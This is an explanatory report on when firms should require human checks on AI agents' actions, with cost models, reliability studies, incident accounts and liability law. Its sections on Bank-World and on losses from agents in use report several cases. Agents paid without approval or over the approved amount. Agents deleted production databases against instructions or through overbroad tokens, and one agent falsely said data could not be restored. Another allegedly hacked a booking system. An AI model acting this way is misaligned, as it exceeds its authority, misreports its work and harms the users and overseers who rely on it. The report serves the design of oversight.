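# Incentives for human verification of AI agent actions

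## What a human check on an AI agent is and who can require one

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Anthropic, a large AI developer, uses nearly the same definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent runs in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs something from a person.

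Because those steps change things outside the conversation, a firm that uses an agent must decide whether a person checks its plan or actions before they take effect. Checking adds wages and slows the work. A firm might still require it because it may have to pay for harm the agent does to others, because it worries about errors in its own business, or because buyers pay more for work that a person has verified.

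When an agent cannot take certain steps until a person approves them, the arrangement is commonly called "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to several older traditions. In aviation the person's job was to prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons it was to authorise consequential acts, and in machine learning it was to supply feedback for training. Someone who approves an agent's actions today has all of these jobs, but a person who can properly authorise a payment may be in a poor position to notice that it is wrong.

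### An agent with forty bills to pay

Suppose a firm's finance manager tells an AI agent to clear the overdue invoices. There are 40 from suppliers, and three are bad. One duplicates a bill the firm has already paid, one is for goods that never arrived, and one has new bank details that a fraudster sent by email.

The agent first turns the instruction into a plan to list the unpaid bills, compare each with the purchase order and the record of goods received, look up the supplier's account, pay, write to the supplier, and report back. It then carries out the plan through tool calls, which are single requests to other software, such as a request to pay $4,200 into a given account. The model operates under instructions and guardrails that Anthropic calls the harness, which can hold a tool call until a person approves it. At the end, the manager receives a report giving the number of bills paid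 and the total.

Some commercial products stop well before payment. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that reads PDF invoices from a mailbox, matches them to vendors and drafts purchase invoices. A person must approve every new vendor record and every conversion of a draft into a purchase invoice. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a blueprint for smaller companies, allows for the agent to release small payments, but none above a threshold. It also bars the agent from changing supplier master data, where a firm normally keeps bank details. Provided the agent pays only into accounts on file, this restriction defeats the fraudster's email before any reviewer sees it.

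### Where a person can look

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. The levels differ in what the reviewer sees and can still undo.

Plan approval is one decision on the whole course of action before it starts. The reviewer reads six lines and learns whether the agent has taken "clear" to mean pay or write off, and whether it intends to look at the record of goods received. The agent has not acted yet, so a correction takes only as long as typing it. IMDA suggests that editing a plan may be more productive than a bare yes or no. Anthropic built a plan step into its coding agent, Claude Code, because users who face dozens of separate prompts sometimes tune them out. The reviewer cannot see the three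 bad bills at this stage, though, because the agent has not opened them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, makes the general point that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in the details of a call.

Action approval requires a separate decision on each step. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses the action, shows the reviewer some context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The reviewer now sees the payee, account and amount for each of the forty payments. The duplicate stands out if the earlier payment appears next to it, and the fraudster's account stands out if the old account number is also shown. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes suspending only the steps that depend on the action under review, so thirty-nine payments could go ahead while one waits.

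Step-by-step review can also miss errors. A person who sees every tool call may overlook the one that matters among hundreds, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns. Other errors are visible only when several steps are considered together. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on fifty tasks in two simulated banks. In 27 of 32 attempts at one task, the models charged a customer twice for the same fees, and all four made this error. They subtracted the processing fees when crediting returned payments, then charged the fees again. No human reviewer took part in the test, but one who saw the credit and the charge separately could reasonably have approved both.

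Action approval works only if the agent waits for the answer. In Bank-World, each approval covered one particular action and amount. Across nine tasks that Rupawalla audited for compliance, agents paid without approval or paid a different amount from the one approved in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they went ahead. One model read its revised request as still pending and transferred $51,800 when it had authority for $43,650. Grok 4.7 had no such breaches, while the other three models had them in 18% to 27% of their attempts. The obvious remedy is to have the payment system block unapproved payments. IMDA recommends enforcing approvals through system-level controls where possible, since a model may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions.

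A firm that does not want forty prompts can have the agent pause only before actions that are hard to reverse. IMDA's examples include permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also lists high-stakes decisions and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. In the invoice case, the agent would do the reading and matching without interruption and pause only before making payments or sending letters.

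How final a payment is depends on the payment system. On the ACH network, which carries many ordinary US bank transfers, Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* permits a reversal only for listed errors, such as a duplicate payment, a wrong recipient or a wrong amount. The reversal must reach the receiving bank within five banking days of settlement, so the firm can reverse the duplicate payment if somebody notices it in time. Non-delivery of goods is not a listed error, so the firm would have to ask the supplier for a refund. Even a permitted reversal may come too late to recover money sent to the fraudster's account.

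For the same reason, the agent has to pause before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" if an agent asks after it has done something irreversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends favouring drafts, dry runs and staged execution, which is how Microsoft's invoice agent operates.

A reviewer can also check a sample of the agent's actions after they have been carried out. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA reports, lets an agent settle password resets and similar reversible requests without an engineer. These make up 60% of its internal IT tickets, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer signs off before anything runs, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. A reviewer who checks afterwards has the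 most information, because the bank statement and the supplier's complaints have come in by then, but can undo little. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, concludes that actions open only to later review should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. A random sample of four bills in forty would miss any particular bad one nine times in ten, but it would be much better at exposing a habit, such as never opening the record of goods received.

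Live monitoring lets a reviewer watch the agent as it works and interrupt it. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through without approval but also interrupt more often. If the agent is making payments, an interruption stops only those still in the queue, and forty may go out before a person can read four. One answer is to have a second AI system, instead of a person, allow or block the agent's actions. Shavit and colleagues expect such monitors to be far faster and cheaper than people, but caution that malicious text that hijacks the agent could also hijack the monitor.

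*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that effective supervision shifts from the action itself to specification beforehand and inspection afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that they set limits and drafted plans with the agent before a run and corrected its output afterwards, but also watched and intervened while it ran. The argument fits poorly with an irreversible payment to a fraudster, because inspection comes too late and the manager who wrote the instruction had no way of knowing about the fraud.

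### A recorded yes and a correct one

Approval is a recorded yes, while verification means finding out whether the plan, action or result is correct and authorised. To verify the fraudster's bill, somebody has to phone the supplier on a number the firm already had. To verify the bill for the missing goods, somebody has to ask the warehouse. Approving either bill takes a click, and the log entry is the same whether or not anyone checked.

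Better approval records help, but even the strictest establish only who approved what. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) would require each approval to record the type of decision, the approver's role, the exact version approved and the time, and would forbid reusing the approval for a different item or risk without an explicit policy. Working products are looser. According to IMDA, a user's approval of a shell command in Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can apply permanently to that project or command, though the software can require a new approval if a later version looks suspicious.

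A human check depends on the evidence the reviewer sees. An agent's fluent explanation verifies nothing, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out, whereas database fields and transaction receipts are independent of the model's account. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary of a bill can't tell whether it matches the bill.

The natural measure of a check is its detection rate, the share of harmful or wrong proposals it catches. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals, since a low rate may mean rubber-stamping. But a very good agent would also produce a low rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a more telling test, which involves slipping known errors into the approval requests and counting how many the reviewers catch.

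### The parties around the check

Several parties have a stake in whether anyone looks at the forty bills, including the developer, which makes the model or agent, and the deployer, the firm that puts it into use and gives it access.

| Party | How it can bring a check about | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the pause into the product or makes it the default | Fewer accidents with its product | Speed, against rivals that ask less often |
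| Deployer | Switches the pause on and assigns staff | Fewer losses, and evidence of care | Wages and time |
| Reviewer | Refuses or escalates, but seldom sets the rule | Paid work and a say in the outcome | Attention, and perhaps the blame |
| Customer or third party | Asks for it in a contract | Protection from errors it cannot see | A higher price or a slower service |
| Insurer | Makes it a condition of cover or of a lower premium | Fewer claims | Clients who prefer a laxer policy |
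| Court or regulator | Imposes a duty in advance, or faults its absence later | Someone identifiable to hold to account | Credibility, if the check turns out to be empty |

In practice, the deployer mostly decides whether to require a human check. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of the documentation for coding agents, found two human approvals that no page linked to a setting, including a rule that the agent cannot approve or merge a proposed code change. It found thirteen others that a user can turn on, turn off or perhaps get permission to bypass. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers build the means to pause and that deployers choose when to use them. Legislators have set requirements for some uses. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act makes effective human oversight a main safeguard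 for high-risk systems. That class may well exclude an agent that pays a firm's suppliers.

When several parties could have required a check and none did, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys a plane ticket to Japan, and the user finds out too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, and the deployer could have blocked unapproved purchases. The user could have chosen not to let the agent buy things, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

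A deployer's incentive to require a human check depends heavily on its borne share of loss, the fraction of the harm it ends up paying for. If the agent pays a bill twice, the deployer loses its own money. If the agent emails one supplier's bank details to another, the first supplier bears the harm unless a court, a contract or a regulator makes the deployer pay for it.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* discusses a legal scholar's warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", someone held responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

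### Two links

Whether a check catches anything depends on whether the firm has reason to require one and whether the reviewer has reason to do it well. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) analyses the relation between a user and an AI agent as what economists call a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party delegates work to another whose knowledge and conduct it cannot fully see. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, incentives and monitoring, will be of much use with systems that work very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

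Human reviewers do respond to pay and blame, so the remedies are more likely to work on them. But the reviewer is a second delegate, and a manager who cannot tell whether the agent opened the record of goods received usually cannot tell whether the reviewer did either. The two links can also fail separately. A firm that wants only a name in the log to show an insurer or a court can get one from a clerk who approves forty actions in two minutes, and a conscientious clerk cannot help if the firm never turned on the approval step.

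## When a check is worth its cost

A firm that counts only its own money should have a person check an agent's proposal when the loss it can expect to avoid is larger than the cost of looking. Let p be the chance that the proposal contains a harmful error, d the detection rate, s the borne share of loss, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of the reviewer's time plus any delay. The check pays when

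p × d × s × L > c.

Without a check, the firm expects to lose p × s × L on each proposal. A reviewer who catches a share d of the errors reduces that loss to p × (1 − d) × s × L. The difference is the left-hand side of the rule.

Suppose 2% of an agent's proposals contain a harmful error, each error costs the firm $5,000 and no one else anything, and delays cost nothing. A reviewer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each proposal and catches 90% of the errors. A thousand proposals will contain about 20 errors, which would cost $100,000 without review. The reviewer catches about 18 of them, saving $90,000 for $10,000 in wages. Each $10 check therefore saves an average of $90.

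| Case | p | d | s | L | Saving per check | Left after paying $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 90% | 1 | $5,000 | $90 | $80 |
| Errors ten times rarer | 0.2% | 90% | 1 | $5,000 | $9 | −$1 |
| Firm bears a tenth of the loss | 2% | 90% | 0.1 | $5,000 | $9 | −$1 |
| Reviewer catches 13.6% | 2% | 13.6% | 1 | $5,000 | $13.60 | $3.60 |

Checking is worth less when the agent makes fewer errors, even though each remaining error costs as much as before. If the firm bears only a tenth of the loss, the check still prevents $90 of harm, but $81 of that would have fallen on other people, and a firm that counts only its own losses will skip the check. Law and contracts largely determine the firm's share of the loss. The 13.6% in the last row comes from research on approval steps, and even a reviewer that poor saves just enough to cover the wages in this example. Because the terms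 multiply, several modest changes can have the same effect as one large change. Halving p, d and s together cuts the saving from $90 to $11.25.

The rule leaves out what happens after the reviewer flags a proposal. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and then chooses how hard to verify the result. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task, which takes time and may also fail. In the example, repairs add little. The reviewer finds an error in 1.8% of proposals, so a $200 repair adds $3.60 to the average cost of a check. False alarms add about another $2 per check if the reviewer wrongly holds up one good proposal in twenty and each takes $40 to sort out.

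A firm can also vary the length of a review. Huang and colleagues assume that initial effort catches the obvious errors, while deeper verification requires expensive work such as recomputing a result or consulting an expert. In one version of their model, each further unit of effort removes the same proportion of the remaining errors. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors in ten minutes would then catch 68% in the first five. In the starting case, the first five minutes save $68, the next five $22, the third five $7 and the fourth $2. If every five minutes costs $5, the firm should stop after fifteen. If errors become ten times rarer, a ten-minute check costs more than it saves, but a five-minute check still saves $6.84 for $5.

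If a firm offers only one kind of review, a small drop in the rate of harmful proposals can end human review altogether. With the other numbers fixed, the ten-minute check saves money when 0.23% of proposals are harmful and loses money at 0.21%, a difference that a minor model upgrade could make. Huang and colleagues find similar jumps in the worker's decision, where a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can move a worker from doing the task by hand to delegating it, or from delegating with verification to delegating without it.

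Reviewers are also scarce. In *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*, Oreskovic (2026) reports a warning from Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer of the security company SentinelOne, that firms can end up with more work to audit than anyone can truly take responsibility for. Elena Kvochko of Trustguard AI recommended using a second AI system to find the first one's mistakes. Even a mediocre automated check can be worth having. One that costs ten cents and catches half the errors saves $50 in the starting case. The human check that follows is then worth half as much, $45, or less if the person tends to miss the same errors as the software.

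### Rare and very large losses

If an error would cost $50 million and has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring each time the agent acts, the expected loss is $500 per action, and a reviewer who catches 90% of such errors saves an average of $450 per check. But the firm has no good way of learning that the chance is one in 100,000. After 10,000 actions without such an error, it can say with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about three in 10,000. A check saves $13,500 on average if the chance is at that upper limit, but only $4.50 if it is one in ten million. A clean record is consistent with both, so the firm cannot use it to decide whether a $10 check is worthwhile.

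This problem is common with agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. An average over ordinary weeks will mostly reflect the minor failures.

Expected value also treats a one in 100,000 chance of losing $50 million as equal to a certain loss of $500. The first loss would bankrupt a firm with $5 million in assets and the second would barely affect it, so its owners may reasonably pay more for a check than the expected-value rule allows. But the firm also has a reason to check less, because it cannot lose more than it has. It would bear at most a tenth of a $50 million loss, which reduces the check's expected value to the firm from $450 to at most $45.

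A firm can avoid the estimate by setting a flat requirement, such as a person's approval for every deletion of customer data. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to measurement. It leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score and treats safety as a hard constraint that must not deteriorate, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average. The paper borrows this idea from older industries. US aviation regulators, for example, set a separate target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

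### Which steps to check first

When someone can undo an action, L is only the cost of noticing and fixing the mistake. If that cost is $50 instead of $5,000, the check in the starting case saves 90 cents and isn't worth $10. This is the economic reason for having an agent pause mainly before steps that are hard to reverse.

The option to undo an action helps only if somebody notices the error before the option expires. Suppose the firm notices four errors in five in time and repairs each for $50, while the fifth costs the full $5,000. The average loss per error is then $1,040, and a check saves $18.72 on average. So a reversible action can still be worth checking if nobody is likely to look at the result.

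The same arithmetic explains why approving a plan is more appealing than approving each action. If a fifty-step job has a 2% chance of a harmful error, spread evenly across the steps, each step has about a 0.04% chance, and checking it saves $1.80 on average. Fifty action approvals at $10 each would cost $500 and save $90. At $1 each, they would still leave a net saving of only $40, and that assumes the reviewer catches 90% of the errors in one minute per step, which is unlikely.

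One plan approval costs $10, but many harmful errors are not visible in the plan. If half come from a misunderstood instruction that the reviewer can spot there, the approval saves $45 of the possible $90. The other half arise later, when the agent departs from the plan or gets a detail wrong. If only two of the fifty steps can cause harm outside the firm, say a payment and an email, the firm can also require approval for those two. Approving both costs $20 and saves up to another $45. With these numbers, the firm does best to use both kinds of approval, provided it has correctly identified the dangerous steps.

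### How reliable agents are now

Applying the rule requires a value for p, and the best recent measurements suggest that a single success rate is a poor guide to it. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, giving each agent every task five times. They used two sets of tasks. The first had 165 tasks that required web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. The second had 26 airline customer-service tasks in which the agent could change bookings and issue refunds.

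The researchers scored consistency separately from accuracy. For each task they took the share of successful runs, doubled it, subtracted one and squared the result, then averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails, because both are perfectly predictable. Four successes out of five score only 0.36, and three score 0.04. Every model did modestly at best, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Accuracy rose quickly over two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Developers have since released stronger models than any in the study, so its absolute scores are out of date, but the gap between accuracy and consistency remains.

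The customer-service results are more useful to a firm with money at stake. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke the rules much less often than the old ones, and severe violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues also found that most agents handled technical faults well, such as a tool timing out, but that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could affect an agent's success. A firm that estimates p from its own tests may therefore get a different figure once managers phrase requests in their own way.

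Checking would be much cheaper if an agent could reliably flag the proposals most likely to be wrong. In the second row of the table, only 0.2% of proposals are harmful and the check loses a dollar. If the agent flagged a tenth of its proposals as doubtful and these contained 80% of the errors, a check on a flagged proposal would save $72 and a check on any other would save $2. The firm could then review only the flagged tenth. Agents cannot yet do this reliably. Rabanser and colleagues found that the average confidence of recent models matches their success rate better than before, but that the models' ability to tell their own successes from their failures improved only on the airline tasks. On the general tasks, this ability showed no clear gain and was worse in some of the newest models.

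*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November, tests more recent models. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model got a whole group right on four tries at each variant, sixteen answers in all. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. All five could solve every group at least once, so they had the ability but did not use it consistently.

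Small differences on a single try became large under this stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency, although refusals to answer accounted for 4.4 points of its shortfall. A firm that compares two agents on their headline accuracy could easily miss the gap in consistency.

These percentages can't go into the rule unadjusted, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and the models answered in one turn without tools. Few wrong answers of this kind would cost anyone $5,000. The errors do show where p is likely to be higher. About 73% of them came from misreading an image, so an agent that works from scanned invoices probably needs more checking than one that reads the same figures from a database. People working without calculators got only 90.8% of the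 original versions right, so a firm's reviewer may not catch everything.

Tests that grade only the outcome can also miss harmful steps. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends measuring everything the agent does during a task, since the final balance may be correct even after a payment that nobody authorised.

A firm needs a more reliable agent when nobody checks the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants partly to the programmer, who reviews the output and can catch mistakes. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may be a useful assistant, they argue, but would be unacceptable working alone.

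### How errors compound over a long task

If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of completing fifty steps without a failure is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 0.61. At 99.9% per step, it is about 0.95. A person who watches an agent complete ten steps perfectly may therefore misjudge how it will do on a long job.

The 0.61 figure is right only if failures at different steps are independent. At the other extreme, an agent that fails at one step fails at every step, so 99% of runs would be entirely correct and 1% would be wrong throughout. Real agents fall somewhere in between, and results from Kelly and colleagues suggest where. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its answers were independent, sixteen in a row would all be correct only 70% of the time, but the model got all sixteen right 92.4% of the time. Its errors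 mostly recurred on the same few questions, so asking again added little risk.

A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail a different one, even a close variant. The twelve best models answered all four variants in a group correctly only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Errors across fifty varied steps may therefore compound nearly as the simple formula predicts. Fifty repetitions of one step should do better on average than the formula predicts, but their failures should come together. The double charge in Rupawalla's simulated banks was a repeated error of this kind, and such an error may affect many customers before a sample exposes it.

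Self-correction also raises the chance of a clean run. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs four out of five before they matter. The effective error rate falls to 0.2%, and the chance of a clean run rises from 0.61 to 0.90. Kelly and colleagues found a similar effect within single answers. When they allowed Gemini 4 Carbon more reasoning, its consistent score on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, which they attribute to the model catching its own mistakes. On questions about images, where longer reasoning does little to correct a misperception, the score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

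Correcting an answer before giving it is easier than correcting an action already taken. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of the cloud-hosting company Railway says that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, and sometimes make it worse while trying to fix it. If so, the steps after an error are more dangerous than those before it, and the simple formula understates the harm. The formula also overstates the harm in one respect, because most failed steps only waste time. The p in the rule counts only errors that do damage and remain when the reviewer looks.

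### Losses from agents in use

Public reports of losses may be unreliable. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster TV4 denied a story about a rogue agent erasing its edited footage. Two database deletions are better documented because, in each case, the company whose system deleted the data acknowledged it.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it. The agent deleted his live production database during a freeze on changes. Lemkin's approval step was only an instruction, which the software did not enforce. According to SFist (2025), he had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", and it ignored the instruction.

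The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it by hand. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data and lost much more. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its restore function and worked on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. NDTV reports that Masad also promised to investigate the cause.

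PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their business. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, on 24 April 2026 the company's founder, Jer Crane, had the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in a test environment. The agent met a problem with its credentials and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and, according to a report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), disrupted PocketOS and its customers for 30 hours.

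*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that opened everything in the account, and it used Railway's programming interface to send a deletion command. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface carried out the same command at once, with no undo and no request for a person's approval. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, so a reviewer who had approved its plan that morning would have seen only a routine task, and a person watching live would have had nine seconds to step in.

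Railway recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. It then extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion, including those made through the API, and delayed the deletion of backups too. It also promised to make clearer how much access each token gives. Railway's own agent, which users can choose instead of an outside one, must hold destructive operations until the user reviews them.

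Amazon added a reviewer after a more doubtful case. In December 2025 a disruption affected one service of AWS, its cloud division. The Stack relays a Financial Times report in which a senior employee blamed engineers who let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon attributes the disruption to a misconfigured role that gave an engineer too much access, and denies that AI was the cause. It says no customer enquired about the interruption, but it still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon staff had not always had colleagues review the output of Kiro, the company's AI coding tool.

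Putting a person between the agent and the live system does not guarantee that errors are caught. After a series of outages on Amazon's retail site in March 2026, Amazon said that only one had involved AI tools. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* quotes the company as saying that, in that incident, an engineer acted on wrong advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have stopped the error but was relying on the advice that caused it. Wharton also reports that Amazon then required more reviews by senior engineers. Amazon disputes this, telling Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

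The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a successful check from July 2026. During one of the institute's tests, an agent proposed a malicious code change without authorisation, and a human reviewer refused it.

Replit and Railway relied mainly on separation and undo, which reduce L or keep the agent away from valuable data. Amazon's peer review is meant to raise d. Separation and undo are much cheaper for a firm, because a 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes final takes none of a reviewer's time. They also weaken the case for human checks, because a $10 approval is no longer worth its cost once a mistaken deletion costs $50 to reverse instead of $5,000. But an undo window works only on things the firm or its suppliers still control, so it can't help once a stranger has read a customer's records.

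## Who is liable when an agent does harm

When an agent quotes a customer the wrong price, the customer initially bears the loss. Courts, statutes and contracts then determine how much of it shifts to the deployer or the developer. The deployer's share is s in the rule for when a check is worth doing.

### Whether the firm answers for its agent

Jake Moffatt needed a flight to his grandmother's funeral. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could claim the cheaper bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the site contradicted this, and the airline refused the refund. He took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won $650.88 in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

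Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. The tribunal answered that the airline had not explained why a customer should double-check one part of its website against another (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

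The ruling carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, and the chatbot reportedly did not use AI. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care. It told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Sookman thinks Air Canada might have defended itself by describing how it trained and tested the system, or by pointing to a disclaimer in its terms.

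The principle behind the ruling is much older. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. A Canadian judge later agreed with Sookman that a computer program is a tool of whoever uses it. An AI agent can depart from its instructions in ways those programs could not, so a defendant might still argue that nobody at the firm chose the harmful act. California has closed off that argument with Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

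When an agent's actions are attributed to a firm, the firm can be sued, but that alone doesn't make human review worthwhile. Suppose one in a thousand answers from an airline's chatbot costs a customer $650. Reading every answer before it goes out would prevent an average of at most 65 cents of harm per answer, so the airline would do better to correct the source the chatbot draws on. Review makes more sense for an agent that makes large payments or sends confidential files, because it takes fewer actions and each can do more damage.

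When several companies help build or run an agent, the victim also has to work out which one to sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer from the class. That customer might blame the user, the company that customised the agent, the cloud provider or the maker of the model.

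### Negligence

Negligence is the main form of fault liability in common-law countries, and requires the victim to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies negligence to firms that delegate work to agents. A firm may be negligent if it selects an agent that cannot do the task safely, or if it fails to supervise the agent. If the agent passes subtasks to other agents, Gabison and Xian expect victims to rely on negligent supervision.

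A firm might also be vicariously liable for what an agent does, as an employer is for what an employee does at work, even if the firm selected and supervised the agent well. Gabison and Xian assume that the firm exercises enough control for this doctrine to apply, but note that current agents cannot enter into a true agency relationship, which requires the consent of both sides. Careful supervision is a defence to a claim of negligent supervision, but under vicarious liability it helps the firm only by preventing accidents.

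US courts often decide what care is reasonable by using a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden, B, was less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Htin applies the formula to human oversight in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*.

This formula resembles the firm's own rule for checking, except that L is everyone's loss, not just the firm's share. The firm that bore a tenth of the loss skipped a $10 check that would have prevented $90 of harm, so a court using the formula should find it negligent and make it pay. A firm that foresees this will check. The short version of the formula leaves out the detection rate. If a reviewer would catch only 5% of the errors, the $10 check prevents $5 of harm, and skipping it is reasonable even though $10 is much less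 than the $100 of expected loss.

Humans cannot check some AI results. Htin gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from patterns too subtle for human eyes. The burden of verifying such a result approaches infinity, so under the formula a clinician who does not verify it is not negligent. A clerk in an accounts office, however, can check most bills by phoning the supplier or asking the warehouse. Negligence law should therefore give firms the strongest incentive for human review where independent evidence is easy to get. Elsewhere it gives them more reason to test the agent or limit its access.

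The standard of care can also rise as accidents accumulate. Htin argues that a failure recorded often enough becomes a known risk, which a developer has a duty to guard against. After the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, a firm that gives an agent full access to its customers' only database would struggle to argue that a deletion was unforeseeable.

Proving carelessness is harder when nobody can explain why the agent acted as it did. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need that explanation. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The comparison is persuasive for an agent that sends a file to the wrong company, but less so for one that accepts a forged invoice, since a careful person might have accepted it too.

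### Product liability

Product liability is often strict, meaning the defendant pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. Gabison and Xian think that agents become more like services as they gain autonomy, which would favour a negligence rule.

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 extends product liability to software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, but not all of them will. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that on 4 December the Austrian government still had no bill before parliament. A directive binds private parties only through national law, so Austrian victims may have to wait.

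The Council of the EU's text of the Directive defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, including for their own use, or sells one under their own name. A firm that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. A deployer that builds an agent on a bought model may therefore be liable as well as the model's developer. If both are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from either.

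Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The definition does not mention approval steps, but a claimant could argue that a consumer's agent should pause before it deletes the consumer's files. The existence of a rival product that does pause would not by itself prove a defect, because the Directive does not treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists. Any incentive this creates falls mainly on the developer, who decides whether the product has a pause at all.

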